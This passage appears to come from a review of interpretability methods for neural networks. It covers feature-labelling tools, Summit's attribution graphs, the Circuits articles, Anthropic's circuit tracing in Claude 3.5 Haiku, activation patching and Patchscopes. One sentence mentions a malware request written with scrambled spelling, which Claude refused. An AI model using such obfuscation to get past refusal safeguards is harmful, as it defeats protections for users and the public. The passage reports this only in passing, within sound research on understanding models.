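Visual analytics researchers have built displays for the same task. ConceptViz, from Zhejiang University, finds features whose labels are similar to a concept the user types and helps the user check them. For each feature, it plots sample passages by how closely their meaning matches the label (horizontal axis) and how strongly they activate the feature (vertical axis). If the label is good, the passages lie along a diagonal. A passage that activates the feature strongly but has little to do with the label stands out in a corner.

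In one example, a user examined a feature labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics". One passage in the suspicious corner was about a factory, and the user concluded that the feature responds mainly to the word "plant". The user then changed the feature's strength while the model continued a sentence about a beautiful garden. LSTMVis, ActiVis and CNNVis had no control for doing this. Strengthening the feature brought more botanical words, and weakening it moved the text away from plants. But this was a poor test of the user's conclusion, because a feature for the word and a feature for vegetation would both have this effect in a sentence about a garden. A sentence about workers arriving at a car plant would distinguish them, as the funeral sentence did for "coffin".

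Li, Wen and colleagues tested ConceptViz with 12 computer science students, all with some knowledge of language models. The students had to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and then explore a concept of their own. They rated the system between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 on every question. The paper does not report how often the students' final interpretations were right.

ConceptViz also finds features by searching the labels it is meant to check, so a feature whose label is completely wrong will rarely appear in a search for its true concept. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the same limitation in their own tool, which retrieves features for lists of everyday concepts and maps how those features relate. A search for "fox" in that tool consistently returned features about Fox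 News.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead start from the whole collection of features and ask whether a bad result comes from the feature or from its label. Their system sorts features into five categories. The right-hand column gives possible examples from the studies by McCann and by Ronge and colleagues. The DECODE team did not classify these examples.

| Category | Meaning | Possible example |
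|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The label fits the shared pattern | The coffee feature that works in three languages |
| Missed syntax | The label omits a pattern in the letters or word forms | "Coffee" for the letters "coff" |
| Missed context | The label omits a shared topic, field or tone | "Plural nouns" for plurals in algebra |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | Some of the five coffee features |
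| Noisy activation | The feature has no coherent pattern | The climate change feature |

A better prompt can fix a label that omits something, but only a new autoencoder can fix a concept split at random. An expert sorts a small number of features by hand, and the system's classifier extends these judgements to the rest. Three experts tried the system on 16,384 features.

No feature comes with a correct label, so the system relies on agreement instead. Three language models write labels independently, three different measures score them, and the expert sees where they agree. Kim, Lee and colleagues borrow the idea from qualitative research, where several people code the same interview, and they acknowledge that the language models may share biases. The BERT experiment shows how agreement can mislead. Two people agreed that there was a pattern in 82 percent of the sets from random directions,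 and they were right about the ten sentences they saw. Three language models that read the same strongest examples could likewise agree on the label "coffee" unless they also see an example containing "coffin".

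## Graphs of influence between units

Suppose the engineer at the skin clinic has tested one channel on photographs of hairs, pen marks and rulers, and is confident that it detects rulers. She still doesn't know how the network uses it, so she would like a diagram with arrows from the edge detectors to the ruler channel, and from there to whatever it affects. Researchers have drawn such diagrams by counting which channels are active across many images, by reading the weights between units, and by replacing a model's neurons with learned features. The arrows mean something different in each method.

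### Summit: one graph for a whole class

*SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) presented a system from Georgia Tech that summarizes how an image classifier handles an entire class, using diagrams the team called attribution graphs. An explanation of one photograph may depend on what else is in it, and comparing many such explanations is tedious. CNNVis had already drawn connections between clusters of neurons, but Hohman and colleagues considered it unsuitable for large datasets with many classes. Summit covers nine layers of GoogLeNet and all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs.

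The nodes in Summit's graphs are channels. For each photograph in a class, Summit takes each channel's highest activation anywhere in the picture and converts it to a share of the layer's total. It then lists channels from the strongest down, as long as their combined share does not exceed 3 percent. If the top four shares are 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 percent, it lists the first three, totaling 2.8 percent. It counts how often each channel is listed across the class.

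The edges come from the way a convolutional layer computes its output. The activations of channel j are a sum of contributions from all the channels in the layer before:

Yⱼ = X₁ ∗ K₁ⱼ + X₂ ∗ K₂ⱼ + … + Xₙ ∗ Kₙⱼ

Here Xᵢ is the sheet of activations of the earlier channel i, and Kᵢⱼ is the small grid of weights that connects it to channel j. The sign ∗ means sliding the grid across the sheet and adding up the products at each position. Each term is itself a sheet, which shows how much channel i contributed to channel j at every position. Summit uses the highest value on the sheet as the influence score:

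L(i, j) = max(Xᵢ ∗ Kᵢⱼ)

For every later channel, it records the five earlier channels with the highest scores. The weight of an edge is the number of photographs in the class for which the earlier channel was among those five.

Hohman and colleagues chose the maximum because they wanted to know how strongly a feature appears, not in how many places. This choice hides inhibition. If a channel contributes 1.5, 0.2, 0.1 and −2.0 at four positions, its score is 1.5, although its contributions add up to −0.2. A channel that only suppresses another will rarely be among the top five. The rule always keeps five channels, even if all are weak.

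The full graph for a class has a few thousand nodes and a few hundred thousand edges, so Summit ranks the nodes with Personalized PageRank. PageRank simulates a walker who usually follows an edge to another node, choosing heavier edges more often, but occasionally jumps to a new starting point. In the personalized version the jumps favour chosen nodes, which in Summit are the channels that were active in many photographs. If the edges from a "hands" channel have weights of 900 towards one channel and 100 towards another, a walker following an edge takes the first nine times out of ten. Channels that the walker visits often get a high rank. Summit keeps the top channels in each layer until they account for 7.5 percent of the layer's total.

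In Summit's web interface, a user picks a class from a map or a list and sees its graph, with each node shown as a feature visualization. Pointing at a channel shows ten image patches that activate it strongly. Summit also draws a separate map of the classes for each layer. "Horse cart" lies near machines such as threshers in the early layers, near animals such as oxen in the middle layers, and near machines again at the end of the network.

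### Why hands appear in the graph for a fish

One example is the tench, a fish that GoogLeNet recognizes accurately. Hohman and colleagues found no fish or water features in the early layers of the tench graph, but many detectors for fingers, hands and people. Fish and scale detectors first appeared in a middle layer, and they responded to the body of the fish, not to its eyes, face or fins. One channel in that layer responds to hands holding fish, and edges lead to it from channels for scales, people and fish. When the researchers then looked at the training photographs, they found that most show a person holding a tench.

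The lionfish served as a comparison because its venomous spines mean people rarely hold it. Its graph contained no people detectors, few fish-part detectors, and many detectors for stripes and quills.

Anyone can confirm the finding about the data by looking at the photographs. Hohman and colleagues go on to write that the tench prediction "is dependent on" the channel for hands holding fish. Their evidence does not establish this, because hands in a photograph activate hand detectors whether or not the network uses those detectors to recognize the fish. Comparing the tench with the lionfish does not settle the question either, since photographs without hands would not activate hand detectors in any case. Summit's graph also stops at the last of the nine layers and has no node for the class score.

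The team also found five channels in the early layers that were highly active for images of every class, one of which responded to the frame of the image. Their high activity made irrelevant features look important in many graphs, so the researchers removed the channels and recomputed everything.

A user could test the tench claim by showing the network a tench in open water, or by suppressing the "hands holding fish" channel and seeing whether the tench score falls. Hohman and colleagues report no such intervention and no user study. They presented Summit to researchers at companies and government laboratories and planned longer studies of those researchers using it on their own models. Their other examples are also untested hypotheses. The graphs for black and brown bears share general bear features and differ in later layers in the colour of fur and face, which is how a person might tell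 the bears apart.

### Reading the weights: the Circuits articles

A trained network's weights are the same for every image, so a diagram based on them does not depend on which images a researcher has collected. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the opening article of the Circuits thread, proposed studying individual neurons and weights as biologists study cells, even if it took thousands of hours. It made three claims, which it described as speculative: features are the basic units of networks and correspond to directions in activation space; weights connect features into circuits that researchers can understand; and similar features and circuits form in different networks. For the third claim, the article offers only anecdotal evidence, such as curve detectors found in four image classifiers.

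A reader can't interpret a weight between two unlabelled units. If an engineer knows that the earlier unit detects straight edges and the later one detects rulers, a large positive weight makes sense, and a large negative one would indicate that something is wrong with her labels.

The article's simplest circuit detects curves. One layer of GoogLeNet contains units that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. They get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in the previous layer. The weights that connect a simple curve detector to a full one at the same angle form a five-by-five grid, in which the positive weights lie along a curve. The full detector therefore responds to short pieces of curve arranged along a longer one.

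An invented three-by-three grid shows the principle:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the constant is −0.4. If an arch activates the simple detector at 1 in the three weighted positions, the later unit's activation is 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. If a flat line activates the simple detector at 0.3 across the middle row, the sum is 0.3 − 0.4, which is negative, so the later unit stays at zero. In GoogLeNet, detectors for the opposite curve have negative weights along the same path. With a weight of −0.5, one piece of the opposite curve at the top would lower the activation from 1.1 to 0.6.

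### Seven arguments for a curve detector

Olah and colleagues offer seven kinds of evidence that these units detect curves. Four of them concern the units' behaviour:

- The synthetic images that activate the units most show curves.
- Photographs that activate them strongly show curves at the expected angle, and photographs that activate them moderately show imperfect or tilted ones.
- Artificial curves activate them only near the expected angle, and straight lines and sharp corners do not activate them strongly.
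- When the researchers gradually rotate a photograph, one unit falls silent and the next in the family becomes active.

The moderately activating photographs help distinguish two units that have the same extremes but differ in between, a problem Geirhos and colleagues later described.

The other three arguments come from the circuit. The weights leading into the units implement a method for detecting curves. The later units that rely on them detect shapes made of curves, such as circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers could build curve detectors by hand. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by following the method they had found in GoogLeNet. When they showed both networks synthetic curves of many radii and angles, the hand-made units roughly matched GoogLeNet's.

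The hand-made network shows that the researchers' account is complete enough to work, which a picture of a unit cannot show. It does not prove that GoogLeNet relies on nothing else. Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand, and the hand-made detectors handled colours and textures poorly, so some of the omitted weights probably matter. Curves are also a favourable case. According to *Curve Detectors*, another article in the thread, the researchers chose curves because they are only a modest step beyond the widely accepted edge detectors, and because artificial curves are easy to generate. A unit for suspicious skin marks would be much harder to test this way.

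A circuit for dog heads spans four layers. One set of units detects heads that face left and another detects heads that face right. The two sets inhibit each other, and later units combine them to respond to heads facing either way. Summit would probably miss the inhibition because of how it scores influence. When the Circuits researchers removed a unit that detects right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right.

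Their third example shows where reading weights becomes difficult. In a middle layer, GoogLeNet has a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues took this as an example of superposition. They point out that if a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, a single weight represents 25 possible connections.

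*Zoom In* also proposes judging evidence by the standard of natural science, under which a person who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when someone edits its weights. Researchers from human-computer interaction tend to want user studies instead, and machine-learning researchers want benchmarks. Olah and colleagues accept that their standard limits them to small claims about small parts of a network.

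### Anthropic's replacement model

Language models also have many polysemantic neurons. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic therefore replace the neurons with learned features before they draw a graph. They did this for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot.

In a transformer, attention heads move information between words, and blocks of neurons process the information at each word. The researchers train a transcoder to imitate these blocks. It works like a sparse autoencoder but predicts a block's output from the block's input, so it can replace part of the model's computation.

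The Anthropic version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature that reads at one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here a(k) is the list of features that read at layer k, W(k→ℓ) holds the weights from those features to layer ℓ, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output of the neurons in layer ℓ. This design shortens the graphs. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks what goes with Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter graph may leave out a real interaction, because in the separate version "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features activated and reinforced one another across layers.

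With 10 million features, the replacement for the small model chose the same next word fragment as the original in about 50 percent of test cases. Ameisen and colleagues used only cases that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence, so the test left out easy predictions. To study a particular prompt, they correct the replacement by adding its errors back as fixed amounts and holding the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The corrected version matches the original exactly on that prompt by design, so the match does not show that the two work in the same way.

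### From a prompt to a graph

The nodes of the 2025 graphs are the active features, the words of the prompt, the errors and the possible outputs. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) adds up the weights along every direct route between the two.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the method with the sum 36 + 59. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a "6 + 9" feature, which supports answers ending in 5. Other features estimate the size of the answer, and the two groups together lead to 95.

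As an invented example, suppose the "ends in 6" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.9 towards the "6 + 9" feature, and the "ends in 9" feature has an activation of 1.5 and a weight of 1.2. Each edge is the activation times the weight, or 1.8, so the two total 3.6. If the "6 + 9" feature becomes active only above 2.5, it needs both inputs. Because the Anthropic team holds the attention patterns fixed, the edges add up exactly to the target's input, unlike the attributions in "The Building Blocks of Interpretability".

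The researchers also show why a model needs a step like "6 + 9". A feature's input is the sum of one amount that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If a feature's input exceeds its threshold on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also exceed it on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no feature can recognize every sum of 5, and nothing else, in a single step.

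Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the table of these scaled edges, the influence of one node on another over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. If 0.7 of the input to the output "95" comes from a feature for that sum, and 0.5 of that feature's input comes from "6 + 9", the path from "6 + 9" to the output has a strength of 0.35. The default setting keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the output. It reduces the number of nodes roughly tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold.

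A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes. The researchers explore it in an interactive display and combine features with similar roles into "supernodes". They group the features by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough, and they leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense.

### Testing the graphs

Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses and test them on the original model. They usually reverse the sign of a group of features and measure the effect on later features and on the answer. When they suppressed "ends in 6" in the sum 36 + 59, the features for the last digit of the answer weakened, while the estimate of its size stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. When they suppressed "ends in 9", the model answered 91, although the same logic predicts 92, from 6 + 6. The graph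 correctly separates the last digit from the estimate of size, but it does not predict every answer.

These tests are less demanding than they look. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next almost has to agree with the graph, because the same weights determine both. Effects further along the path are more informative. The researchers also report that they usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, and often had to push features well below zero to change an answer.

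Their broader measurements depend less on which examples they chose. In 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two orderings agree perfectly. In another test, they made the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. An engineer could therefore rely more on short paths in such a graph than on long ones.

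The graphs also leave part of the computation unexplained. When the small model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", features and words supply 80 percent of the input to the important nodes. But only 61 percent of the influence on the answer leads all the way back to the words of the prompt. The rest comes from error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

In some cases the errors or the frozen attention hide all the steps of interest. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" occurred earlier, and omits the step in which the model finds the word that followed "Aunt". The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War shows that the model answers "B" because it attends to "B", but not how it recognized 1945 as correct. When the model refused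 a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source.

The method also misses features that matter because they have been suppressed. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, other features suppress the "can't answer" features when a question is about a familiar person, so a graph of active features would leave them out. To find them, Ameisen and colleagues compared a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the invented Michael Batkin.

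### Extensions and open problems

A graph of one prompt shows little about what the model does in general, but researchers can compare graphs for several prompts. A companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku compared graphs for the same prompt in three languages and, according to Willison in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, found similar circuits in each.

The weights between learned features do not depend on the prompt, so they could in theory provide a permanent diagram like those in the Circuits articles. But many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting each connection by how often and how strongly its two features are active together. This tends to remove inhibitory connections, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is never active at the same time as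 it. The weights were easiest to understand for two-digit addition, where the team could check each feature on all 10,000 possible sums.

Researchers outside Anthropic can now make such graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes *circuit-tracer*, a library for popular open-weight models that participants in the company's fellowship programme worked on with Decode Research. Neuronpedia hosts the interactive display. The library can also set a feature to any value and show how the model's output changes, so a user can test an arrow in the same program that drew it, which Summit did not allow.

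The labels of learned features can also mislead, according to research from 2026 that did not test attribution graphs. Ronge and colleagues found a "coffee" feature that responded to the letters "coff", and McCann found many features sharing one label. An arrow between two features can therefore be correct even if its interpretation is wrong. As a precaution, Ameisen and colleagues mostly label features by hand, using examples from weak to strong activation and the words that each feature makes more likely. Even so, they at first mistook "6 + 9" features for features that represent any sum ending in 5. They noticed the error because they could check every case for addition, which is impossible for a feature that concerns, say, harmful requests.

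Sparse features can also be too narrow. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active for all twelve. Larger transcoders tended to have even narrower features. Grouping features into supernodes works around this for one prompt, but makes it harder to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

### Same name, different graphs

| | Summit | Circuits articles | Anthropic's attribution graphs |
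|---|---|---|---|
| Node | A channel | A feature, often a single unit | A learned feature at one word fragment, a word of the prompt, an error or an output |
| Edge | The number of photographs in which one channel was among the five strongest influences on another | The weights between two features | The source's activation times the weights along all direct routes |
| One input or a whole class | A whole class | Neither; the weights hold for every input | One prompt |
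| Weights or activations | Both, reduced to counts | Weights, with activations used to label the features | Both |
| Causal test | None reported | A hand-made copy; removing a unit | Changing features in the original model |
| Interface | A web page with graphs for all 1,000 classes | Figures in the articles and web pages of each unit's weights | An interactive graph, later with controls for changing features |

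*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides mechanistic methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene in it. Summit uses only observation. The Circuits articles rely mostly on observation but add some interventions. The 2025 method depends on intervention because its graph describes a replacement model, not the original.

At the clinic, a Summit graph would quickly show the engineer that ruler detectors are active on many photographs in the "cancerous" class, which might prompt her to check the data. From the weights, she could work out how the ruler channel would affect the score on any photograph, provided that the channel detects only rulers. A graph in the Anthropic style, adapted to images, would address the patient's question, since it concerns one prediction, but only the engineer could read it. Ameisen and colleagues write that their graphs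 take considerable time and effort to understand, and they measure how closely the graphs match the model, not whether the graphs help anyone make better decisions.

The shared name does not show that the 2025 method came from Summit. The text of *Circuit Tracing* doesn't discuss Summit. It describes its graph construction as essentially the method of Dunefsky and colleagues, extended to cross-layer transcoders. Summit and the Anthropic method both rank nodes by adding up influence along paths of every length, but Summit starts from channels that are often active and follows the edges forward, while the Anthropic method starts from the output and works back. Summing over paths is also standard mathematics for graphs, which either team could have learned elsewhere.

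The Circuits article *Zoom In* cites Summit among visualizations that had hinted at a rich world of features inside networks. Olah and colleagues therefore knew of the system, but they built their circuits from weights and did not adopt Summit's counts or ranking.

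## Researchers who worked on both sides, and whether they joined the fields

Researchers who moved between the two fields may have connected them more than citations such as the one to Summit did. Several people who had built displays or explanations later analysed units, directions and circuits, and author lists and affiliations show when. It is harder to establish whether they brought their techniques and standards of evidence with them.

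### Seven careers

Adam Pearce moved most directly between the fields. In 2021, while at Google, he co-wrote the BERT study, which warned against naming a neuron after the texts that activate it most. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) lists him at Google Research beside Lucas Dixon, one of PAIR's leaders. By March 2025 he was at Anthropic, where he was one of eight core contributors to the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues. He was still there in July, when *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended those graphs to explain attention patterns, which the March version had held fixed.

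Shan Carter and Ludwig Schubert kept working with Chris Olah as his research moved from visualization to circuits. Schubert co-wrote "Feature Visualization" and wrote most of the Lucid library with Olah and Alexander Mordvintsev. Carter helped design the interfaces in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and was the first author of the activation atlas paper. Both co-wrote Distill's 2021 article on multimodal neurons, which respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words. Carter later joined Anthropic and co-wrote the 2025 paper on attribution graphs.

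Martin Wattenberg worked in visualization for many years before he studied neural networks. By his own account (Berkman Klein Center, *Martin Wattenberg*), he earned a doctorate in mathematics, worked on early interactive journalism at SmartMoney.com, and led IBM's Visual Communication Lab with Fernanda Viégas. The lab created Many Eyes, a public platform for visualizing data. At Google he first helped make visualizations for products such as Search and YouTube. He and Viégas then worked on TCAV, the BERT study and Othello-GPT. Wattenberg also worked with Anthropic researchers on the 2022 study of superposition.

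David Bau came from computer vision at MIT, where he led Network Dissection. He later co-wrote the first Othello-GPT study, and Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a 2024 workshop series on mechanistic interpretability that Bau helped organize. Sebastian Gehrmann changed methods while at Harvard, where he helped build LSTMVis and later became one of three equal lead authors of *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020).

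| Person | Earlier work | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Shan Carter | 2018: interface design for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*; 2019: activation atlas | 2021: multimodal neurons; 2025: attribution graphs, at Anthropic |
| Ludwig Schubert | 2017: feature visualization; 2018: Lucid | 2021: multimodal neurons |
| Adam Pearce | 2021: BERT study, at Google; 2024: Patchscopes, at Google Research | 2025: attribution graphs, at Anthropic |
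| Martin Wattenberg | Before Google: IBM's visualization lab; 2017: PAIR and TCAV | 2022: superposition and Othello-GPT; 2023: linear directions in Othello-GPT |
| Fernanda Viégas | Before Google: IBM's visualization lab; 2017: PAIR and TCAV | 2021: BERT study; 2022: Othello-GPT |
| David Bau | 2017: Network Dissection, at MIT | 2022: Othello-GPT; 2024: mechanistic interpretability workshops |
| Sebastian Gehrmann | 2016: LSTMVis, at Harvard | 2020: causal mediation analysis, at Harvard |

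The table includes only people who crossed between the fields, and many more researchers publish at IEEE VIS, so it cannot show that crossing was common. The seven also differed in how much their subject changed. Wattenberg, Viégas and Gehrmann went from visualization to experiments on a network's internal representations. The earliest work listed for Carter, Schubert and Pearce already concerns the inside of networks, so their entries show a change of employer more than a change of subject.

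Two other people mattered, though neither has a documented move of this kind. Arvind Satyanarayan created most of the final interfaces in the 2018 Distill article while he was a visiting researcher at Google Brain. Been Kim, the first author of TCAV, also co-wrote "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018). Saphra and Wiegreffe cite seven papers, including this one, for the distrust of saliency maps when Olah wanted a different name for his own work. Kim, who built explanations for users, therefore helped raise doubts about methods from which mechanistic interpretability set itself apart.

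### Swapping an activation between two sentences

LIT's pronoun example revealed a 45.5-point gap between male and female pronouns, but not which part of the model produced it. In the same year, Vig and colleagues published a method for finding the parts responsible for such gaps. They divide earlier research into structural methods, such as probes, and behavioural methods, such as tests on specially written sentences. They take this distinction from a paper by Ian Tenney, LIT's lead author, and two colleagues. Probes can find information that the model never uses, and behavioural tests can expose a bias without locating it, so Vig and colleagues wanted one analysis that covered both structure and behaviour.

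They adapted causal mediation analysis, a method for separating the routes by which a treatment works. Suppose a drug affects a disease but also causes headaches, and patients take aspirin for the headaches. If the aspirin also affects the disease, the drug has a direct effect and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. In a language model, the changed word in a sentence corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or an attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

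One of their test sentences begins "The nurse said that". They measure the model's preference for the pronoun that goes against the stereotype:

y = probability of "he" / probability of "she"

They then replace "nurse" with "man" and measure y again.

| Sentence begins | "he" | "she" | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

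The total effect is the proportional change between the two runs, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find a single neuron's contribution, the researchers add two mixed runs. In the first, the model reads "man", but they set the neuron to its activation for "nurse". In the second, the model reads "nurse", but they set the neuron to its activation for "man".

direct effect = y(man, neuron as for nurse) / y(nurse) − 1

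indirect effect = y(nurse, neuron as for man) / y(nurse) − 1

Suppose y is 12.6 in the first mixed run and 0.21 in the second. The direct effect is 12.6 / 0.14 − 1 = 89, and the indirect effect is 0.21 / 0.14 − 1 = 0.5, so this neuron carries little of the change. The engineer at the clinic could do the same using a photograph with and without the ruler, swapping only the activation of the ruler channel.

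Researchers can run a language model on the same sentence under every condition. In a medical trial, they have to compare groups of patients, because one patient can't both receive and not receive a drug at the same time.

Vig and colleagues applied the method to several versions of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, and to five other models. Relatively few components carried much of the gender effect. Some components amplified one another, and others worked fairly independently. The direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised the researchers because networks are not linear. If y were the product of two factors, one from the neuron and one from the rest of the network, and each were 1 for "nurse" and 3 for "man", the total effect would be 9 − 1 = 8. The direct and indirect effects would each be only 3 − 1 = 2, leaving half of the total in neither. The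 results held for all three of the models that predict the next word, and to a lesser extent for the three that fill in missing words.

The researchers also found larger effects in larger models, and suggest that these models may absorb more bias from their training text. The effect could also grow because better models more strongly prefer "he" after "the man", which is ordinary grammar. If y for "man" doubled to 26.2 while y for "nurse" stayed at 0.14, the total effect would rise from 92.6 to about 186 without the model being any more biased about nurses. Comparing y for "nurse" alone across models would separate the two explanations.

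Researchers now call the basic operation activation patching. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Vig's team and a 2020 paper by Geiger and colleagues with first applying it to neural networks. Ameisen and colleagues count causal mediation analysis and activation patching among the most common techniques for refining hypotheses about circuits by hand. They add that such techniques generally do not produce edges with interpretable weights, which is one reason their own graphs use learned features and linear connections. Automated versions of patching also take a lot of compute because they need a new run of the model for every step.

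Gehrmann, who had built a visual analytics tool, therefore also helped create a standard technique of circuits research. The technique's theory comes from research on causality, especially Judea Pearl's work, rather than from the tool. Yonatan Belinkov, another of the paper's lead authors, helped found the main workshop on interpreting language models. The paper mentions LSTMVis once, as an interactive aid for finding components that capture some property, in a passage about methods that don't connect such components to the model's behaviour. Gehrmann's experience may have shown him what his earlier tool lacked, but the paper gives no evidence of that.

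### Asking a model to describe an activation

Activation patching usually shows where in a network some information matters. Ghandeharioun and colleagues use the same operation to find out what an activation contains, and have a language model put the answer into words. A Patchscope, as they call one configuration of the method, works in four steps:

1. Run a model on a source prompt and record the activations at one word and one layer.
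2. Transform these activations if necessary, for instance to fit a different model.
3. Run a target prompt that contains a placeholder, up to a chosen layer.
4. Replace the placeholder's activations with the recorded ones and let the model continue.

In symbols, the replacement is

h(target) ← f(h(source))

where h is a list of activations and f is the transformation. If the target prompt is "The capital of X is", the continuation shows whether the model can get from the recorded activations to a capital city. With "Tell me facts about X", it shows which person or thing the activations bring to mind for the model. A probe for capitals needs a list of possible answers and labelled training examples. The prompt needs neither.

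The scheme includes several older methods as special cases. If f changes nothing and the target is the model's last layer, the result is the logit lens, which shows the word the model would predict next if it stopped computing early. Other researchers replace an activation with zeros to test whether the output depends on it, which is the case f(h) = 0. This helps organize the field by showing that methods for reading activations and methods for switching them off differ mainly in what the researcher inserts and where.

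The team tested one configuration on four language models to see how early in the computation they could tell which word a model would choose next. Their target prompt repeated words, as in "cat → cat; tree → tree", to encourage the model to repeat whatever they had inserted. From the tenth layer onwards, this configuration predicted the choice better than the logit lens and a trained variant of it in all four models. On twelve tasks that required facts or common sense, another configuration significantly outperformed probes in six and was about as good in five, although it used no training data.

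One example followed the last word of "Alexander the Great" through the layers. The continuation referred first to Great Britain, then to the Great Depression, and finally to Alexander the Great. The model seems to start with the word "Great" and gradually connect it to the words before it. The team also used the method to correct errors on questions that require two factual steps, where the model could do each step separately but failed to combine them. Accuracy rose from 19.57 percent when the model answered directly to 50 percent with the method, compared with 35.71 percent when the model reasoned step by step in writing.

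These explanations need careful reading because the model keeps computing after the replacement. If the researcher inserts activations for "Denmark" and the model continues with "Copenhagen", the later layers may have supplied the capital, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. The method shows what a model can derive from an activation. The source prompt can't add anything after the replacement, but the activation need not contain the whole answer. This is more of a concern when a stronger model describes the activations of a weaker one, as in their experiment with two sizes of the chatbot Vicuna, because the stronger model may know facts that the weaker one doesn't.

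Patchscopes is the best example of a technique that moved from intervention research towards explanations in ordinary language. It has clear links to PAIR, since Dixon and Pearce are among its five researchers and the code is on PAIR's website. Its links to visualization are weaker. The team cites LSTMVis and TCAV among other ways to inspect activations, but treats probes and methods like the logit lens as most closely related to Patchscopes. The results above measure how well the answers match facts and predictions, but don't show whether reading the answers helps a person understand the model better.

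### Which warnings reached circuits research

Visualization researchers have long studied how displays mislead people, and one of their rules reached the study of neurons. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls for interfaces that don't mislead their users and notes a similar principle in Jock Mackinlay's 1986 work on generating charts automatically. The citation shows familiarity with this standard, but not that the paper's own interfaces met it.

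The BERT study's warning was taken up more widely, including by researchers outside Google who analyse the inside of language models. Neo, Cohen and Barez responded to it directly when they labelled neurons in language models, and Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the study among the evidence that single neurons have several meanings.

Ameisen and colleagues follow the same advice in much of their work, but present it as a lesson from their own mistakes. When they first labelled the addition features from examples of text, they struggled to tell whether a feature responded only to certain inputs or just seemed to because those inputs were common in their dataset. Almost the same problem had appeared with neuron 221 in BERT. Pearce worked on both papers and may have brought the concern with him, but a team that regularly labels features would probably have met the problem without him.

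A warning about attribution took longer to have an effect. In 2018, Olah's team cited research, some of it co-written by Been Kim, that found many attribution methods unreliable. They admitted that an attribution can depend on the order in which inputs are removed. Olah and Carter again worked on the 2025 graphs, where the direct connections between features are exactly linear for a given prompt, so the order no longer matters for those connections. The paper gives this linearity as a reason for the design, because it makes attribution "a well-defined, principled operation".

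Practices from visual analytics also continue in the 2025 work. Ameisen and colleagues list more powerful visualizations among the differences between their method and its closest predecessors. Their internal version of the interface has a grid of movable panels, which lets researchers try new ways of examining features and scale the display up to thousands of features. As in ActiVis, users select items in one view and inspect them in another. But how often users of those panels reach the right conclusion is untested, as it was for ActiVis.

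### Interfaces older than PAIR

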